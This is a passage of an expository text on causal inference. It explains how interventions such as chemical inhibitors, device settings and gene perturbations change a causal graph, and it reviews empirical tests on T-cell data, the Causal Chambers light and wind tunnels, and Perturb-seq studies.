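Suppose Mek has a high reading in 60% of cells, and Erk is active in 80% of those cells and 10% of the rest. If U0126 blocks Mek completely but doesn't affect its phosphorylation, Mek's reading will still be high in 60% of cells, but Erk will be active in only 10% of all cells. The correct edit therefore keeps the factor for Mek's reading and replaces the factor for Erk. An analyst who treats U0126 as do(Mek = low) will be right about Erk but wrong to expect a low Mek reading in every cell. An analyst who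 puts the measured Mek readings into the old factor for Erk will wrongly predict that Erk is active in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% of cells.

The AKT inhibitor, by contrast, keeps the protein AKT away from the cell membrane, where AKT normally becomes phosphorylated and active. Both its activity and its measured level should therefore fall, so it is reasonable to replace the factor for AKT. Two chemicals listed as inhibitors in a catalogue can thus require different edits to the graph.

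### Treating the targets as unknown

Eaton and Murphy (2007), in *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, inferred from the data which molecules each chemical affected. They added a variable for each chemical, like the regime indicator F in the hormone example, but allowed it to have arrows into several molecules. Biologists sometimes call an intervention that affects more than its target a "fat hand". No arrows could enter the chemical variables, because the experimenters had decided when to add each chemical.

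Their algorithm calculates the probability of each arrow given the data, averaging over all the graphs it allows. They first tested it on simulated data from a network of five yes-or-no variables. When the program was not given the intervention's target, its estimates of the arrows were less certain with the same amount of data. With enough data, it still recovered the graph as precisely as the intervention allowed.

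They then analysed the T-cell data, with each measurement classified as low, medium or high. Six chemicals had targets among the 11 molecules, and the program found all of those targets except PKC, the target of G06976. It also found that the chemicals typically affected some of their target's immediate neighbours. For example, it drew arrows from psitectorigenin, which inhibits production of the phospholipid PIP2, to both PIP2 and the neighbouring protein PLCγ.

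Eaton and Murphy consider this biologically plausible because a chemical may act on an unmeasured molecule that influences several measured ones. If so, an analyst who replaces only the factor for PIP2 will mispredict PLCγ. But an extra arrow doesn't prove a side effect, because the program allowed no feedback or hidden common causes among the proteins, and an arrow from a chemical could compensate for that restriction. A missing arrow is also only weak evidence that there is no side effect, because this analysis allowed each molecule at most two parents, including chemicals.

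### Predicting a chemical the model has not seen

Duvenaud and colleagues used the same cells to compare models by their predictions rather than their arrows. They repeatedly fitted each model to nine tenths of the cells and scored its predictions for the rest. Models that ignored which chemical a cell had received predicted poorly. A DAG model that learned each chemical's targets from the data did significantly better than one that assumed each chemical set only its intended target. This supports Eaton and Murphy's finding that the interventions were imprecise.

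Models without a DAG did as well as the DAGs or better. One fitted a separate distribution to the cells from each condition. This approach works when the training data include hundreds of cells treated with the same chemical, but it can't predict the effect of a new chemical.

The truncated factorisation is most useful for a chemical that nobody has tried. To test this case, Duvenaud and colleagues took each chemical in turn, trained the models on the other conditions, and predicted the cells treated with that chemical. All the methods did about equally well, including those that ignored the chemicals.

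The causal graph therefore gave no clear advantage in the task where it should have helped most. This is evidence against using a learned DAG with assumed targets on these data, but much weaker evidence against the truncated factorisation itself. The graph might have been wrong, the chemicals probably had side effects, and T-cell signalling contains feedback loops.

### Devices with a known graph

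*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two devices built to provide real data from systems whose causal relationships are understood. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, a movable hatch and several barometers. A computer can set 21 of its 32 variables. The other is a light tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers, and light sensors before, between and after them. The computer can set 32 of its 41 variables, not counting camera images.

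The graphs come from physics and knowledge of the components, but Gamella and colleagues also checked every arrow with a randomised experiment. To check an arrow from X to Y, they chose two settings that differed only in X. The computer picked one at random before each measurement and waited a random time between measurements. They compared the distributions of Y under the two settings, which clearly differed for all 57 arrows in the light tunnel's standard graph.

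In the wind tunnel, the arrow from the exhaust fan to the intake pressure was harder to confirm because the fan changed the pressure by only a few pascals, while a windy day in Zurich caused fluctuations of about 100 pascals. The first test gave a p-value of 0.082, and a more powerful one gave 0.029.

Missing arrows are less certain, because an effect may be too weak to detect. Hidden common causes also remain, such as the air pressure outside, which affects all the barometers.

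### Predictions in the light tunnel

Gamella and colleagues tested whether one mechanism stayed the same when they intervened elsewhere. They fitted linear models of the first sensor's infrared reading to 100 measurements, then tested the models after changing the light source, a polariser or the sensors' exposure times. The model that used only the reading's known parents (the red, green and blue settings) was the most stable. Models that included other sensors were more accurate under the original conditions but did worse after interventions that affected those sensors.

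Modularity predicts this result, since a longer exposure at another sensor changes that sensor's reading but not how the light source affects the first sensor. However, the test covers only one factor, not a complete predicted distribution.

In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) report a test closer to the procedure above. They used 10,000 measurements to predict how the visible-light reading at the first sensor would respond to changes in other variables. Each figure below is the change in that reading, in standard deviations, when the other variable moves from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

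| Variable changed | True effect | Adjustment using the graph | Association alone | FADO, without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.515 | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.074 |
| Green light | 0.980 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.463 |
| Blue light | 1.701 | 1.584 | 1.584 | 0.658 |
| Electric current reading | 0 | −0.006 | 1.345 | 0.422 |
| Infrared reading, second sensor | 0 | 0.031 | 1.375 | 0.922 |
| Angle reading, first polariser | 0 | −0.298 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

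The true effects of the lights come from experiments. According to the graph, the three readings have no effect, since altering a recorded number wouldn't change the light in the tunnel.

The graph's predictions for the three colours are within 7% of the measured effects. Association alone gives the same figures because the device set each colour at random. The two methods differ for the current and infrared readings, which rise with the brightness of the light source and so are strongly associated with the outcome. Adjusting for the source almost removes this association.

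Adjustment fails for the angle reading, which follows the polariser's setting so closely that it barely varies once we hold the setting fixed. The estimate of −0.298 probably reflects this lack of variation, which is a positivity problem rather than an error in the graph.

Knowing the graph made a large difference on this device. FADO is a neural network that Flaxman and colleagues trained on simulated causal models to predict effects without a graph. It underestimates the effects of all three colours and predicts a larger effect for the second infrared reading than for any colour.

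The test is still fairly easy, because the random settings leave no confounding between the colours and the outcome. A harder test would let one colour influence another. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) uses data of this kind. The computer made green depend on red, and blue depend on green, for 10,000 measurements. It then broke the links into one colour at a time, with 10,000 measurements each time.

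In the first set, red is a confounder of green and the sensor readings. An analyst could fit the factors to this set, replace the factor for green, and compare the predicted readings with those from the set in which green no longer depended on red. The paper instead uses the data to learn the graph. Without knowing which colour each intervention targeted, its program recovered all 23 reference arrows between the colours and from the colours to the sensors. Recovering the arrows does not test how well the resulting graph predicts an intervention.

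Other programs have had less success. Gamella and colleagues tried two on the light tunnel. The programs found the strong effects of the light source but did poorly on those of the polarisers and the small lamps beside the sensors. The researchers ran a third program on measurements of the wind tunnel over time, and it did about as well as random guessing.

### A hidden common cause in the light tunnel

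An analyst can also be misled by taking every missing arrow in a published graph as proof of no effect. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, considered a graph of the light tunnel in which the light source is the only reason readings at different sensors are related. If so, the readings should be independent once the colour settings are fixed, but statistical tests rejected this independence in most of the training conditions.

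Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light that reaches all the sensors. This fits their finding that adding the second sensor's readings to the colour settings improved predictions of an outcome based on the first sensor. Under the mistaken graph, the other sensors would add nothing useful to the colour settings for this prediction.

They could detect the problem without intervening, but to find out whether background light is the cause, they would need another experiment, such as shielding the tunnel or varying the light around it.

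### Large gene-perturbation experiments

Nobody has a complete causal graph for the thousands of genes in a human cell. Perturb-seq experiments alter the activity of chosen genes in many cells and measure the activity of other genes in each cell. They provide a great deal of intervention data, but a method that uses a causal graph must first learn the graph or take it from incomplete biological databases.

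*Identifying biological perturbation targets* (2024) tests a program called Cdn on the five largest Perturb-seq data sets available at the time. Cdn learns one graph from unperturbed cells and another from perturbed cells, then compares the two to infer which genes the experimenters targeted. It outperformed the best existing methods, and its accuracy fell only slightly on cell types missing from its training data.

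That score measures how well Cdn identifies the target of an intervention, which is the reverse of predicting the result. A program could score well by detecting a change in the target gene's own activity, even if it couldn't predict the effects on other genes. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting perturbation targets* (2024), cites studies that question how well existing models predict those effects.

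*Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) presents a method for predicting the effects of drugs. The method learns a causal graph together with a rule that translates a drug's features, such as its dose, into interventions on the graph. It can then predict the effects of combinations of features that were not in its training data. On single-cell drug data, its predictions were about as accurate as those of methods without a causal structure, but the graph helped to explain how a drug might work.

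*Causal machine learning for single-cell genomics* (2025) still describes prediction under new experimental conditions as an open problem. No experiment has yet produced the correct gene graph, so these results don't show how accurate the truncated factorisation would be with it.
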